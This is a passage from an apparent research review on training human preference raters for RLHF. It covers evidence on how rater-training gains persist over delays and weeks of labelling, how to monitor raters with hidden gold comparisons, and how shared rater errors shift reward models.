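A distorted earring identifies an artificial face only because some generators draw earrings badly. Once developers fix the fault, a person who still looks for it gains nothing, and may wrongly reject a real photograph with an odd earring. Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines to need changes for future technology. They also note that developers could use the same training material to improve their generators.

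Two older studies of morphed photographs, which blend several people's faces into one, suggest that training people to detect fakes helps less once the obvious faults disappear. As Gray and colleagues report, Robertson and colleagues (2018) taught people to look for faults such as blurred hair and jawlines, and detection improved. Kramer and colleagues (2019) removed those faults, taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found no benefit. Gray and colleagues expect that, as GANs improve, the effect of their own training will shrink in the same way.

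RLHF could make the cues raters learn go out of date even faster. If raters learn to spot invented dates and consistently reject summaries that contain them, the reward model will tend to score such summaries lower, and the language model trained on those scores will produce fewer invented dates. More of the remaining errors will then be ones the raters don't notice. This is an inference from how RLHF works, and none of these studies tested it.

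A criterion, unlike a cue, remains useful when the model changes. Checking every claim against the post should still work on a newer model, whereas checking only the dates, because the old model often got them wrong, relies on a cue like the distorted earring. Studies of AI detection mostly teach cues because there is no deeper criterion for telling whether a machine made something. They therefore probably make transfer to new models look harder than it would be for a criterion such as accuracy.

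A company could find out which of the two its raters have learned by comparing three groups on the new model's summaries. One group trains on the old model's examples, another trains on the new model's examples, and a control group practises without answers. Suppose they score 70%, 75% and 66%. Training on the old examples then adds 4 percentage points over the control group, compared with 9 for the new examples. If both trained groups scored 67%, new examples would be no better than old ones, and the company would need to look for the problem in the summaries themselves, or in a checking method that no longer finds their errors.

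## How much remains after a delay without practice

Raters can also lose a gain over time, even on the kind of comparison they trained on. No published experiment seems to have trained preference raters, given them a set period without practice, and then tested them alongside an untrained group. Most of the evidence on delays comes from similar experiments with people who score managers, job candidates or medical trainees.

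### Frame-of-reference training

Many of these experiments use frame-of-reference training, the method McCusker and Hauenstein tested, which teaches raters a shared standard. A typical session lasts about 45 minutes and has five steps.

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality to be scored, such as leadership or decisiveness, and the meaning of the points on its scale.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn a high or a low score. A manager who asks an employee for input, for example, shows leadership.
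3. The trainees watch a recorded practice case and score it.
4. They put their scores on a whiteboard and discuss the differences.
5. The trainer gives the right score for each quality and explains it.

The person in the practice case does well on some qualities and badly on others, so a trainee who scores everything by overall impression will get some of them wrong, just as a counterexample catches a rater who relies on a surface feature. The control group often spends the same 45 minutes hearing the definitions and watching a general film about assessing performance. Any difference between the groups then comes from the examples, the practice and the feedback.

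*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt in which frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, a typical trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

Gorman explains the effect through schemas. A schema is knowledge that a person has built up from experience and uses to organise new information, such as an idea of which behaviours make up good leadership. The training is supposed to replace each rater's own schema with the experts'. In Gorman's experiment, trained raters' schemas were closer to an expert schema than the control group's were, and raters with more accurate schemas tended to give more accurate ratings. If training does replace the schema, more of the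 gain should remain after a break than if raters had only memorised a few cases.

### Two days and two weeks

A delay can affect raters' memory of the training and their memory of the performances they rate. *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays* (Sulsky and Day, 1994) separated the two by randomly assigning 150 people to frame-of-reference training or minimal training, and to one of three schedules. Some people trained, watched the performances and rated them without a delay. Others trained and watched the performances, then rated them two days later. The rest trained, then came back two days later to watch and rate.

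Preference raters only have to remember the standard, because both outputs stay on the screen while they decide. They are like people who watch and rate on the same day, whereas people who rate two days after watching also have to remember what they saw.

Overall, the results supported the idea that training works by giving raters categories for what they see, but the effect of training depended on the delay and on the type of accuracy. Sulsky and Day measured both distance accuracy, which is how close a rater's scores are to the experts' scores, and correlational accuracy, which is how well the rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores.

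Suppose experts give three managers 4, 3 and 2 points. One rater gives them 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 4, 2 and 3. The second rater's average error is smaller, at 0.67 points compared with 1 point. But the first rater ranks the managers correctly, and so would pick the better one from any pair. Correlational accuracy is therefore the better guide to how someone would do as a preference rater. Training that mainly corrects raters who are too generous or too strict can reduce their average error without changing any of their choices between two outputs.

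Two experiments used a longer delay. Roch and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Frame of reference rater training issues*, found that the training could improve accuracy even when two weeks passed before the rating task. Trained raters also recalled more behaviours from the performances, but the quality of what they recalled didn't necessarily improve unless the training also covered how to observe behaviour.

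Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, measured ratings and schemas immediately after training and again after two weeks in which raters didn't use what they had learned. (In an assessment centre, observers score candidates for a job or promotion on a set of exercises, such as a staged meeting with an employee.) Training had made both ratings and schemas more accurate at both times. This study is the closest match to the delayed test described earlier, and the result for schemas suggests that raters had retained the standard itself.

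Training can still have a detectable effect after two weeks even if much of the initial gain has been lost. In the invented example from earlier, with 40 raters per group, the standard error of a gain is about 2 points, so a gain that fell from 9 points to 4.5 would still be statistically significant.

### Six months later

A much older experiment, *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975), tested managers after a longer delay. It randomly assigned 60 managers at a large corporation to a workshop, a group discussion or no training. Workshop participants watched recorded job interviews, rated the candidates, predicted how the interviewer would rate them, and discussed the reasons. The discussion group learned the definitions of the rating errors covered in the workshop and came up with examples and solutions, but had no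 videos to practise on.

Six months later, all 60 managers rated new candidates on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers had prepared two versions of each test, which differed only in something that shouldn't affect the rating. Ten managers from each group saw each version.

| What differed between the versions | Workshop | Discussion | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate seen after a strong one / after a weak one | 5.8 / 5.9 | 3.9 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 6.5 |
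| Candidate from a disadvantaged background / a middle-class one | 3.7 / 4.7 | 4.8 / 4.4 | 3.4 / 5.9 |
| Poor answers first / good answers first | 7.5 / 7.0 | 7.0 / 4.7 | 5.8 / 5.6 |
| Education rated after an unfavourable file / a favourable one | 8.1 / 8.5 | 8.2 / 8.4 | 6.8 / 8.4 |

Untrained managers showed significant differences on three of the four tests. The discussion group showed one, giving higher ratings when the good answers came last. The workshop group showed none, and Latham and colleagues concluded that these managers made none of the errors.

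The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for some errors than for others. On the first test, the order of the candidates changed untrained managers' ratings by 3.5 points and workshop managers' ratings by 0.1. The 3.4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the second test, the candidate's background changed the ratings by 2.5 points without training and by 1.0 after the workshop. The 1.5-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so the workshop may have done nothing about this bias. Ten managers per version are too few for a 1-point effect to be significant.

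We also can't tell what share of the initial effect survived, because the managers took no test right after the training. The six months weren't free of practice either. Latham and colleagues chose managers whose jobs involved frequent appraisals or hiring decisions, so the managers had many opportunities to use what they had learned. Finally, raters can avoid these errors and still judge badly. According to Gorman, older programmes that taught raters to avoid errors such as giving everyone high scores reduced those errors but made the ratings less accurate.

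### Training for clinical examiners

Results for doctors who assess students and junior colleagues are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Weitz and colleagues with 21 physicians.

In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, some of the 21 physicians attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four recorded examinations and discussed them as a group. Four days later, all 21 began scoring videos of 242 medical students. The workshop had no measurable effect on how close the physicians' scores came to an expert panel's, but it made the physicians who attended stricter.

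In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then assessed trainees stitching and tying knots. Maniar measured how well the surgeons agreed at first and after a delay, and found no significant effect of training.

Both groups of doctors were small. With 47 people split about evenly, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting training's average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, but less than a 30% chance if half the effect has faded. With 21 people, the chance is below 50% even for the full effect. These null results are therefore weak evidence that the training had no effect, and they don't show whether it never worked or worked at first and then wore off.

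Two other studies tested raters months after training. In a small study by Newble and colleagues, examiners scored five recorded physical examinations, and then one group received no training, another received feedback on their scores, and a third received feedback and further training. When they scored the recordings again two months later, there were no notable differences. Holmboe and colleagues tested medical teachers eight months after an intensive course. The trained teachers were stricter and used a narrower range for some of their ratings. This shows that the effects of a course can last for most of a year, but stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and strictness alone wouldn't change which of two outputs a rater picks.

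Raters' impressions can be wrong here too, as they were in the painting experiments. Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of rater training on reliability and accuracy of mini-CEX scores*, ran a randomised trial of a workshop for doctors who watch a trainee see a patient and score the encounter on a short form. The doctors' confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a 1-to-6 scale, but the workshop didn't improve their accuracy.

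The doctors' individual scores for live encounters were no more precise after the workshop than before. The standard error of measurement, the typical random error in a score, stayed about the same. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between encounters, rose from 0.18 to 0.34. With the same random error, it can rise this much only if the variance between encounters more than doubles. The doctors may have seen a more varied set of encounters, or may have spread their scores further apart.

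### What carries over to comparing AI outputs

Preference raters may retain their training better or worse than assessors who score people, because the tasks differ. An assessor watches a conversation once, takes notes and scores several qualities, while a preference rater can reread both texts and often gives only one verdict, which requires less memory. But a preference rater who remembers that accuracy matters most may still have lost the habit of checking every claim, and frame-of-reference experiments don't measure that habit.

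Preference raters can also make more comparisons in a few hours of paid work than an assessor makes in a whole experiment, so they may quickly recover a forgotten standard, or just as quickly settle into a different one. The two-week results make it plausible that raters keep part of a gain over a short break, but a company can't use them to estimate what percentage its raters will keep.

### A formula for forgetting

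None of these experiments traces how a gain shrinks from week to week. A formula could fill the gap, and work on teaching crowd workers offers one that looks suitable. Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, describe a teaching program called JEDI, which assumes that a learner's memory of earlier examples fades exponentially. After example t, the learner updates a rule in two steps:

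v_t = β × v_(t−1) + g_t

w_t = w_(t−1) − η × v_t

Here w is a list of numbers that describes the learner's current rule. The gradient g_t is a change to those numbers that increases the error on example t, so subtracting it makes the rule fit that example better. The step size is η, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the learner's memory.

If β is 0.5, the newest example counts fully in the current step, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter. Zhou and colleagues treat 1 / (1 − β) as the number of examples a learner can hold in memory, which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 8 when β is 0.875.

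This formula measures time in examples, not in days or weeks. It also doesn't include forgetting, since every step changes w permanently and an early example keeps adding to the rule through later steps. With three examples, a β of 0.5 and a constant step size, the first gradient has a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in the final rule, the second 1.5 and the third 1. The rule stops changing when the teaching stops, so the formula predicts no loss over a two-week break.

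Zhou and colleagues tested JEDI on simulated learners and on 58 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students learned to sort pictures of cats, or of animals from the dog family, into wild and domestic. To estimate each student's β, the researchers briefly showed a few images and asked the student to recall their order. They assigned the students in rotation to JEDI or one of three other methods, including the adaptive program by Johns and colleagues. After the teaching, each student labelled 100 images.

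JEDI produced the largest improvement on both sets of animals, and on cats it was the only method that produced any. But each combination of method and animal set had only about seven students. JEDI also showed people 20, 30 or 40 teaching images depending on their memory, while the other methods always showed 30. The researchers measured improvement against each student's performance on the first teaching examples and had no untaught group for comparison. The experiment is some evidence that JEDI is a good way to choose examples. It included no delayed test, so it provides no evidence about how much people remember weeks later.

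### The half-life of a gain

The idea of exponential decay can still be applied directly to a gain measured in days:

gain after t days = initial gain × 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the time in which the gain halves. In the invented example, where a gain of 9 points fell to 5 after two weeks,

h = 14 × ln 2 / ln(9/5), or about 16.5 days.

This calculation assumes the pattern, so it isn't evidence for it. The gain could also have dropped to 5 points within a few days and stayed there.

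| Days after training | Steady decay | Quick drop, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 56 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

Steady decay and a plateau both fit the two measurements perfectly, but the company would make different decisions depending on which is true. If the gain decays steadily, almost none of it remains after eight weeks, and the company would have to repeat the training. If the gain levels off, raters who have been away for eight weeks are as good as those who have been away for two.

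Telling these patterns apart requires testing at three or more times. Suppose the gain is 4 points on a third test on day 28, so the raters lost 4 points in the first two weeks and 1 in the next two. If each two-week loss continues to be a quarter of the one before, the gain will level off at about 3.7 points. Three measurements are just enough to calculate the starting gain, the plateau and the speed of the fall, so a fourth is needed to check whether the curve has the right shape.

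The third test would distinguish the two patterns in the table better on day 56 than on day 28. They differ by 2.2 points on day 28, about the standard error of a single gain with 40 raters per group, and by 4.1 points on day 56. Even then, a company would want several times as many raters, because the first two gains are also uncertain. In the invented example, the 95% interval for retention ran from about 0.1 to 1.2, which is consistent with anything from a half-life of four days to no forgetting.

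Repeated tests may slow trained raters' forgetting by reminding them of the standard they learned. Giving the control group the same tests accounts for ordinary practice but not for these reminders, because control raters never learned the standard. To avoid this problem, the company could randomly divide the trained raters into groups and give each group only one delayed test, with a different test day for each.

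### Raters who don't come back

More raters are likely to miss the last test as the delay gets longer. As in the puzzle experiments by Doroudi and colleagues, those who leave may differ from those who stay. If they do, a simple comparison of averages mixes forgetting with a change in who is taking the test.

Suppose the 40 trained raters average 78% immediately after training, and the 28 who come back two weeks later average 74%. If those 28 averaged 81% on the first test, they have lost 7 points, although the group average fell by only 4. The 12 who didn't come back had averaged 71%, so their absence raised the later average.

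The control group's averages should also include only the raters who returned. Suppose the whole control group averaged 69% on the first test, but the raters who returned averaged 71% on that test and now average 69%.

| How the company calculates the gain | Right after training | Two weeks later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took each test | 78 − 69 = 9 | 74 − 69 = 5 | 56% |
| Returning raters in the trained group only | 81 − 69 = 12 | 74 − 69 = 5 | 42% |
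| Returning raters in both groups | 81 − 71 = 10 | 74 − 69 = 5 | 50% |

The second row is misleading because it compares the stronger members of one group with everyone in the other. The last row treats the groups alike. If people are more likely to return after a good first score, their scores would tend to fall through luck alone, and the last row also cancels some of that fall.

Restricting both groups to the raters who returned still leaves two problems. The company assigned raters to the groups at random, but the raters decided whether to return. If a demanding course drives away weak raters who would have stayed in the control group, the returning groups are no longer comparable. The result also applies only to people who came back. If the 12 missing trained raters had also lost 7 points, they would have scored 64% on the later test, and the full trained group would have averaged 71%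 instead of 74%.

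## What happens to the gain over weeks of labelling

The delayed tests in the last section followed a break from rating, but preference raters on contract rarely get one. They may judge hundreds of comparisons a week, mostly without learning whether they were right, so they keep practising whatever rule they use.

Practice can strengthen a rater's habit of checking every claim in a summary against the post and make the checking faster. But a rater can also get faster by checking less. Suppose one summary in each pair contains an invented detail, which is equally likely to be any of its five claims. A rater who checks all five always finds it, while one who checks only three finds it 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The second rater finishes sooner and sees no sign of the extra mistakes.

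Practice can also entrench an error. The learner in STRICT gives up a rule only when a correct answer contradicts it, and in ordinary labelling nobody supplies the correct answers. A rater who leaves training with the rule "longer is better" can apply it to 1,000 comparisons without being shown that it is wrong.

Testing organisations use the word "drift" for a gradual change in a rater's standard over a long period of work. Unlike the forgetting described in the last section, drift affects people who use the standard every day.

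### The same dialogues before and after the main work

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) compared people's labels from the start and end of a project that lasted about four weeks. The 25 labellers read AI-generated dialogues and marked which of 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, each contained. Five were psychologists, five were communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents, whom the researchers count as non-experts. Because the participants labelled dialogues rather than choosing between two outputs, the study is indirect evidence about preference raters.

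Everyone first attended a training session on social influence and the definitions. Each person then labelled 30 dialogues in one week, 174 or 175 others over the next two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch.

| Measure | First round | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labellers, everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement between labellers, experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement between labellers, non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
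| Average minutes per dialogue | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Average certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |

(The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

The overall rise in agreement was not statistically significant. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that labelling increased agreement among people with prior knowledge, but only two experts labelled each dialogue, and their agreement rose by only about 0.02. Experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, going from 2.3 to 3.3 per dialogue, while non-experts stayed at about 2.5.

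The labellers' ratings of their own competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and their self-confidence by 0.39. The doctors in the trial by Cook and colleagues also became more confident, but not more accurate. We can't tell whether the labellers became more accurate, because the dialogues had no gold answers and agreement between labellers is a weak substitute.

The design leaves several possible explanations for the changes. People labelled the same 30 dialogues twice, and they may have noticed more on the second reading even without any practice in between. They may also have remembered some of their earlier answers. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings, which could also have changed the labels. The study could have isolated the effect of the main work by having a second group label the 30 dialogues, attend the same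 session, do other work for two weeks and then label the dialogues again.

### Better models from the later labels

Markiewicz and colleagues also used the two sets of labels to teach language models the task. They showed DeepSeek-V3.2 some labelled dialogues as examples and asked it to label others. They scored it by overlap, the number of techniques in both the model's answer and the reference answer divided by the number in at least one of them. If the reference answer is flattery and "give to take" and the model's answer is only flattery, the overlap is 0.5.

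| Examples shown | With first-round labels | With repeat labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

These are averages over 10 runs. With 30 examples, the difference of 0.015 is several times what chance variation between runs would produce. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each set gave a similar but smaller difference (0.268 compared with 0.275).

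The repeat labels resemble the labels from the main work more closely than the first-round labels do. The researchers take this as a sign that the later labels are better, but their reference answers came from the same 25 people during the two weeks of main work. People may have improved early and stayed better. They may also have settled into a shared habit, right or wrong, or the question session, held before both the main work and the repeat, may have changed how they used the definitions.

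The benefit also depended on how the researchers combined the labels. It appeared when they kept only techniques that at least three of the five labellers had marked. When they required only two labellers, the models did much worse overall and the differences between the two rounds were not significant.

### Changing one's mind

On average, labellers in this study kept 65% of their technique labels in the repeat. They kept 75% of their "door-in-the-face" labels (asking for something large so that a smaller request seems reasonable) but only 41% of their "liking" labels. Some "liking" labels changed to "labelling", a more specific technique, and Markiewicz and colleagues interpret such changes as finer distinctions.

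A 2023 study of hate-speech labelling by Abercrombie and colleagues found that people's agreement with their own earlier labels falls over time. This is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether a rater has become more or less accurate. Suppose a rater gets 80 of 100 gold comparisons right and later changes 10 answers. Accuracy rises to 90% if those 10 were wrong before and falls to 70% if they were right, but agreement with the earlier answers is 90% either way. A company that retrained everyone whose answers had changed would therefore retrain some people who had just corrected their mistakes.

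### Months of crowd work

The longest records come from simpler tasks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or verified such questions and answers. The figures below compare the start of each person's work with the end, and cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks.

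| Task | Length of project | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying them | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers became about 25% faster at verification, and their accuracy hardly changed. Their descriptions and questions did become somewhat more repetitive. About 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions used stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. These answers still counted as correct, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

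Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so they could have missed a drift shared by all the workers. Two checks make a large shared drift unlikely. Six months later, three new workers voted on each of 15,000 items, and the majority decision was the same for 99.3% of the items. The researchers also judged a sample of 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%.

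The results apply to people who stayed. Of the 2,179 workers who wrote questions and answers, for example, only 128 reached 100 tasks, and those who were doing badly may have left earlier. The tasks also differ from preference rating, because most people can tell whether a phrase describes a picture without first learning a new standard that they could later forget. Stable accuracy on such a task doesn't show that raters will keep a recently learned criterion that conflicts with their own preference for long answers.

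In a year-long project at IBM, an error persisted despite a lot of practice. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups who wrote test conversations with a chatbot and corrected its answers. Seven people inside the company could ask the researchers questions and get immediate replies. Forty people at an outside firm received instructions and feedback only through an intermediary.

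The instructions required people to check the chatbot's source passages before editing its answer. All seven insiders later described the steps in the right order. Of the ten outside workers in the survey who had each written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps in the wrong order. In a later review, 87% of the insiders' conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outside workers'. The closer feedback insiders received may partly explain the gap, but they also had more experience, earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per accepted conversation, and did the reviewing themselves.

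### Help during the work

A company can try to prevent entrenched errors by correcting raters as they work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelAId*, built a program that warns people when they have probably made a mistake. They tested it on paid participants, who marked obstacles and missing kerb ramps in street images on a platform that maps pavement accessibility. When the program detected a likely error, it showed participants a short tip and a prompt to confirm they were sure. They could also open a page of common mistakes.

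The researchers randomly assigned 34 people to work with or without the warnings. In a single session, 89% of the labels placed with warnings were correct, compared with 64% of those placed without them. Most of the difference came from kerb ramps, where people without warnings placed 487 wrong labels and those with warnings placed 23.

The program gave only 172 warnings, while the groups differed by 579 wrong labels, so deleting the flagged labels can't explain the whole gap. Many people in the group with warnings must have avoided mistakes that the program never had to flag, or the groups must have differed for other reasons. One participant had been marking the driveways of houses as kerb ramps until they read on the page of common mistakes that these don't count. A single correction like this can prevent dozens of errors. But with 17 people per group, a few people who marked every driveway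 could also have produced much of the gap.

Li and colleagues didn't have anyone label images after switching the warnings off, so they didn't directly measure whether the benefit lasts. The closest evidence comes from a picture quiz that everyone took without help before and after the session. Scores rose by 1.31 points in the group with warnings and by 1.35 in the other group. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the warnings could have increased or reduced learning by a point. The quiz is therefore no evidence that people learned more about the subject from the warnings than from the ordinary work.

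Wrong warnings are another risk. Only 36% of the warnings about obstacles were justified. Participants rejected 83% of them, but less confident raters might accept them, and a wrong warning can then undo a good lesson, just as an error in the answer key can. A company with a program that gives such warnings could switch it off for a random half of its raters and compare the two groups on gold comparisons over the following weeks.

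### Hidden gold comparisons

Many companies check whether raters still apply the standard by mixing unmarked gold comparisons into ordinary work. Because raters can't tell which items are gold, the results reflect their normal effort, whereas an announced test shows what they can do when they know someone is watching.

A weekly score based on only a few gold comparisons can miss a real decline in a rater's accuracy. For a rater who is right 78% of the time and sees 20 gold comparisons a week, the score has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 20), or about 9 points. If the rater's true accuracy falls to 70%, the 8-point drop is smaller than that standard error.

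Pooling 200 answers, for example from 10 raters, reduces the standard error to about 3 points. This makes a fall that affects everyone much easier to see, though the difference between two such weeks still has a standard error of about 4 points. Pooling also hides who has changed. If one of the 10 raters falls from 78% to 50% and the others stay the same, the average drops by less than 3 points.

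The company could instead collect one rater's answers over a longer time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 78% to 70%, it would need about 180 gold answers after the fall, even if it knew the earlier accuracy exactly and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 a week, that takes nine weeks, longer than the six weeks Lambert gives for a typical contract.

Hata and colleagues' prediction of workers' later quality looks more encouraging, but it used a lot of checked work. A worker's average on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of the work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for guessing that every worker was average. Those five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, and other workers had checked all of them. A preference rater who gets 20 gold comparisons a week would need more than three weeks to complete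 70.

Workers can also fail a strict accuracy threshold through bad luck when it is based on only a few items. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues hid three gold items in every task of 58 and rejected work when a worker's score on the last 30 gold items fell below a limit. In the strict groups, the limit was 96%, which allows one mistake in 30. A worker who is right 95% of the time would fall below it about 45% of the time.

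The limit had no clear effect on accuracy. Workers averaged between 93% and 95% whether the limit was 96% or 70%, and whether or not they could see their score. But the limit did affect who stayed, since 200 of the 267 workers in the group with a strict limit and a visible score stopped once their score fell below the limit. A threshold of this kind mainly selects raters, as a qualifying test does.

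### Why repeated gold items spoil the check

If raters see the same gold comparisons again, the company may be measuring their memory. Suppose a rater's accuracy on new comparisons has fallen from 78% to 70%, but the rater recognises 27% of the gold items and remembers the right answers. The rater's gold score is then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.70, or about 78%, which hides the fall. Raters who never learned the right answers can also hide a fall by repeating their own earlier answers, because their score on those items stays the same.

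Hata and colleagues avoided this by preparing 11,290 different gold items. Workers saw 34,998 gold items in all, about 31 each, so few workers can have seen the same one often. But the items were deliberately obvious. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such items catch careless workers, but a rater who has drifted back to the length rule would pass them all. To detect this drift, a company needs gold comparisons in which the longer summary is wrong, and it has to keep making new comparisons from the current model's outputs.

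### When to give a refresher

A refresher is a short repeat of training that restores a gain. If a gain halves every h days, as in the formula for forgetting, the time until it reaches the lowest level the company will accept is

t = h × log₂(initial gain / lowest acceptable gain)

In the invented example, the initial gain was 9 points and its half-life was 16.5 days. To keep the gain at 6 points or more, the company would need a refresher every t = 16.5 × log₂(9/6) days, or about every 10 days. If each refresher restored the full 9 points, the gain would average about 7.4 points.

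This date is only as reliable as the half-life estimate. The example data fit anything from a half-life of four days, which would require a refresher every two or three days, to no forgetting at all. If the gain instead drops quickly to a plateau of 5 points after every session, raters would spend most of each 10-day cycle below the target. The estimate also came from raters on a break, and daily practice could slow or speed up the loss.

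Hidden gold comparisons can't quickly confirm a loss either. A loss of 3 points would lower accuracy from 78% to 75%, but with 40 raters who each judge 20 gold comparisons a week, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of about 2 points. The planned date for the refresher would pass before the company could be confident of the loss.

The closest experiment on refreshers comes from essay scoring. Raters for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, take calibration tests on essays with known scores, partly to prevent drift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* reports a study of 46 experienced raters, who each scored up to 630 essays. The researchers found that calibrating on the first day influenced accuracy for at least three scoring days, and concluded that daily calibration may not be necessary. Accuracy may also have depended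 on the type of essay question.

A loss would be hard to detect in three days. With a half-life of 16.5 days, a 9-point gain would fall by only about 1 point in that time. Experienced raters had also used the standard many times before, so they may need fewer reminders than people who learned it last week. The result suggests that raters don't need training every morning, but it doesn't show whether they need it every two weeks.

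Calibration tests can still help a company decide who needs a refresher. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored 75 GRE essays as a calibration set and then 100 more. Those who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. This shows that the test identifies stronger raters, but it doesn't show that taking the test improves their accuracy.

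Longer studies of rater training are rare even in essay scoring. According to *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020), most of what is known about rater training comes from experiments that focus on short-term effects. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to receive refresher training or none.

A company could run a trial of refresher training during ordinary work. After two weeks, it would randomly choose half of its raters for a refresher, while the other half spent the same time on practice comparisons without answers. Both halves would then judge new gold comparisons hidden in their work. If the refresher restored 3 points and each rater judged 50 gold comparisons, the company would need about 130 raters in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It would also have to keep testing both halves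 for several weeks, because a benefit that fades within days would hardly justify repeating the refresher.

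## Whether the gain reaches the reward model

Companies train raters to get a better reward model, but more accurate labels don't guarantee one. How much the reward model improves depends on which mistakes the training removes, because mistakes that most raters share don't cancel out over many labels as some others do.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose careful raters pick the accurate summary over the padded one 80% of the time, but slips of attention flip a share ε of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of the accurate summary is then

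ε + (1 − 2ε) × 0.8

and the logistic formula turns that share into a score difference.

| Labels flipped at random | Labels for the accurate summary | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

Random errors shrink the difference in score, but the accurate summary still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Carelessness alone can't raise the error rate above half, because even the coin-flipping rater in the model by Liu and colleagues is wrong only half the time.

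Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly has to rank outputs correctly. If a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, halving every score doesn't change which one it keeps. Random errors still add to the cost, because it takes more labels to detect a smaller difference. With 20% of labels flipped, the accurate summary's lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 18, so the company needs roughly (30/18)², or 2.8 times, as many labels to detect that lead. It could buy those labels instead of training its raters.

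Buying more labels doesn't correct an error that raters share. In the earlier case, 60% of raters follow length and 40% follow accuracy. When the longer summary is less accurate, 60% of individual labels are therefore wrong, and the reward model ranks that summary higher however many labels it learns from.

Taking a majority vote makes this worse. If the company draws five raters independently from this group, the vote is wrong whenever at least three of them follow length, which has a probability of

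10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The majority is therefore wrong about 68% of the time, and with 25 raters it would be wrong about 85% of the time. If each rater were instead wrong 30% of the time at random, a vote of five would cut the error rate to 16%.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. If a share f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of picking one output has shifted by δ, the average chance shifts by f × δ, no matter how many labels the company collects. The paper is about raters working under stress and offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers rather than data, but the algebra applies to any shared shift. If the chance shifts by 15 percentage points for 20% of the labels, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the score difference changes by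 about 0.12.

Training the language model can enlarge a shift this small. Developers usually add a penalty of strength λ that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, changing the score difference between two outputs by Δr multiplies the odds of the model producing one rather than the other by e^(Δr/λ). If Δr is 0.12 and λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

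Improvements grow in the same way. If training raises the share of raters who pick the accurate summary over the padded one from 40% to 80%, the score difference between the two rises from −0.41 to 1.39. Even with a λ of 1, the odds of an accurate summary over a padded one become six times what they would have been with the untrained raters' labels.

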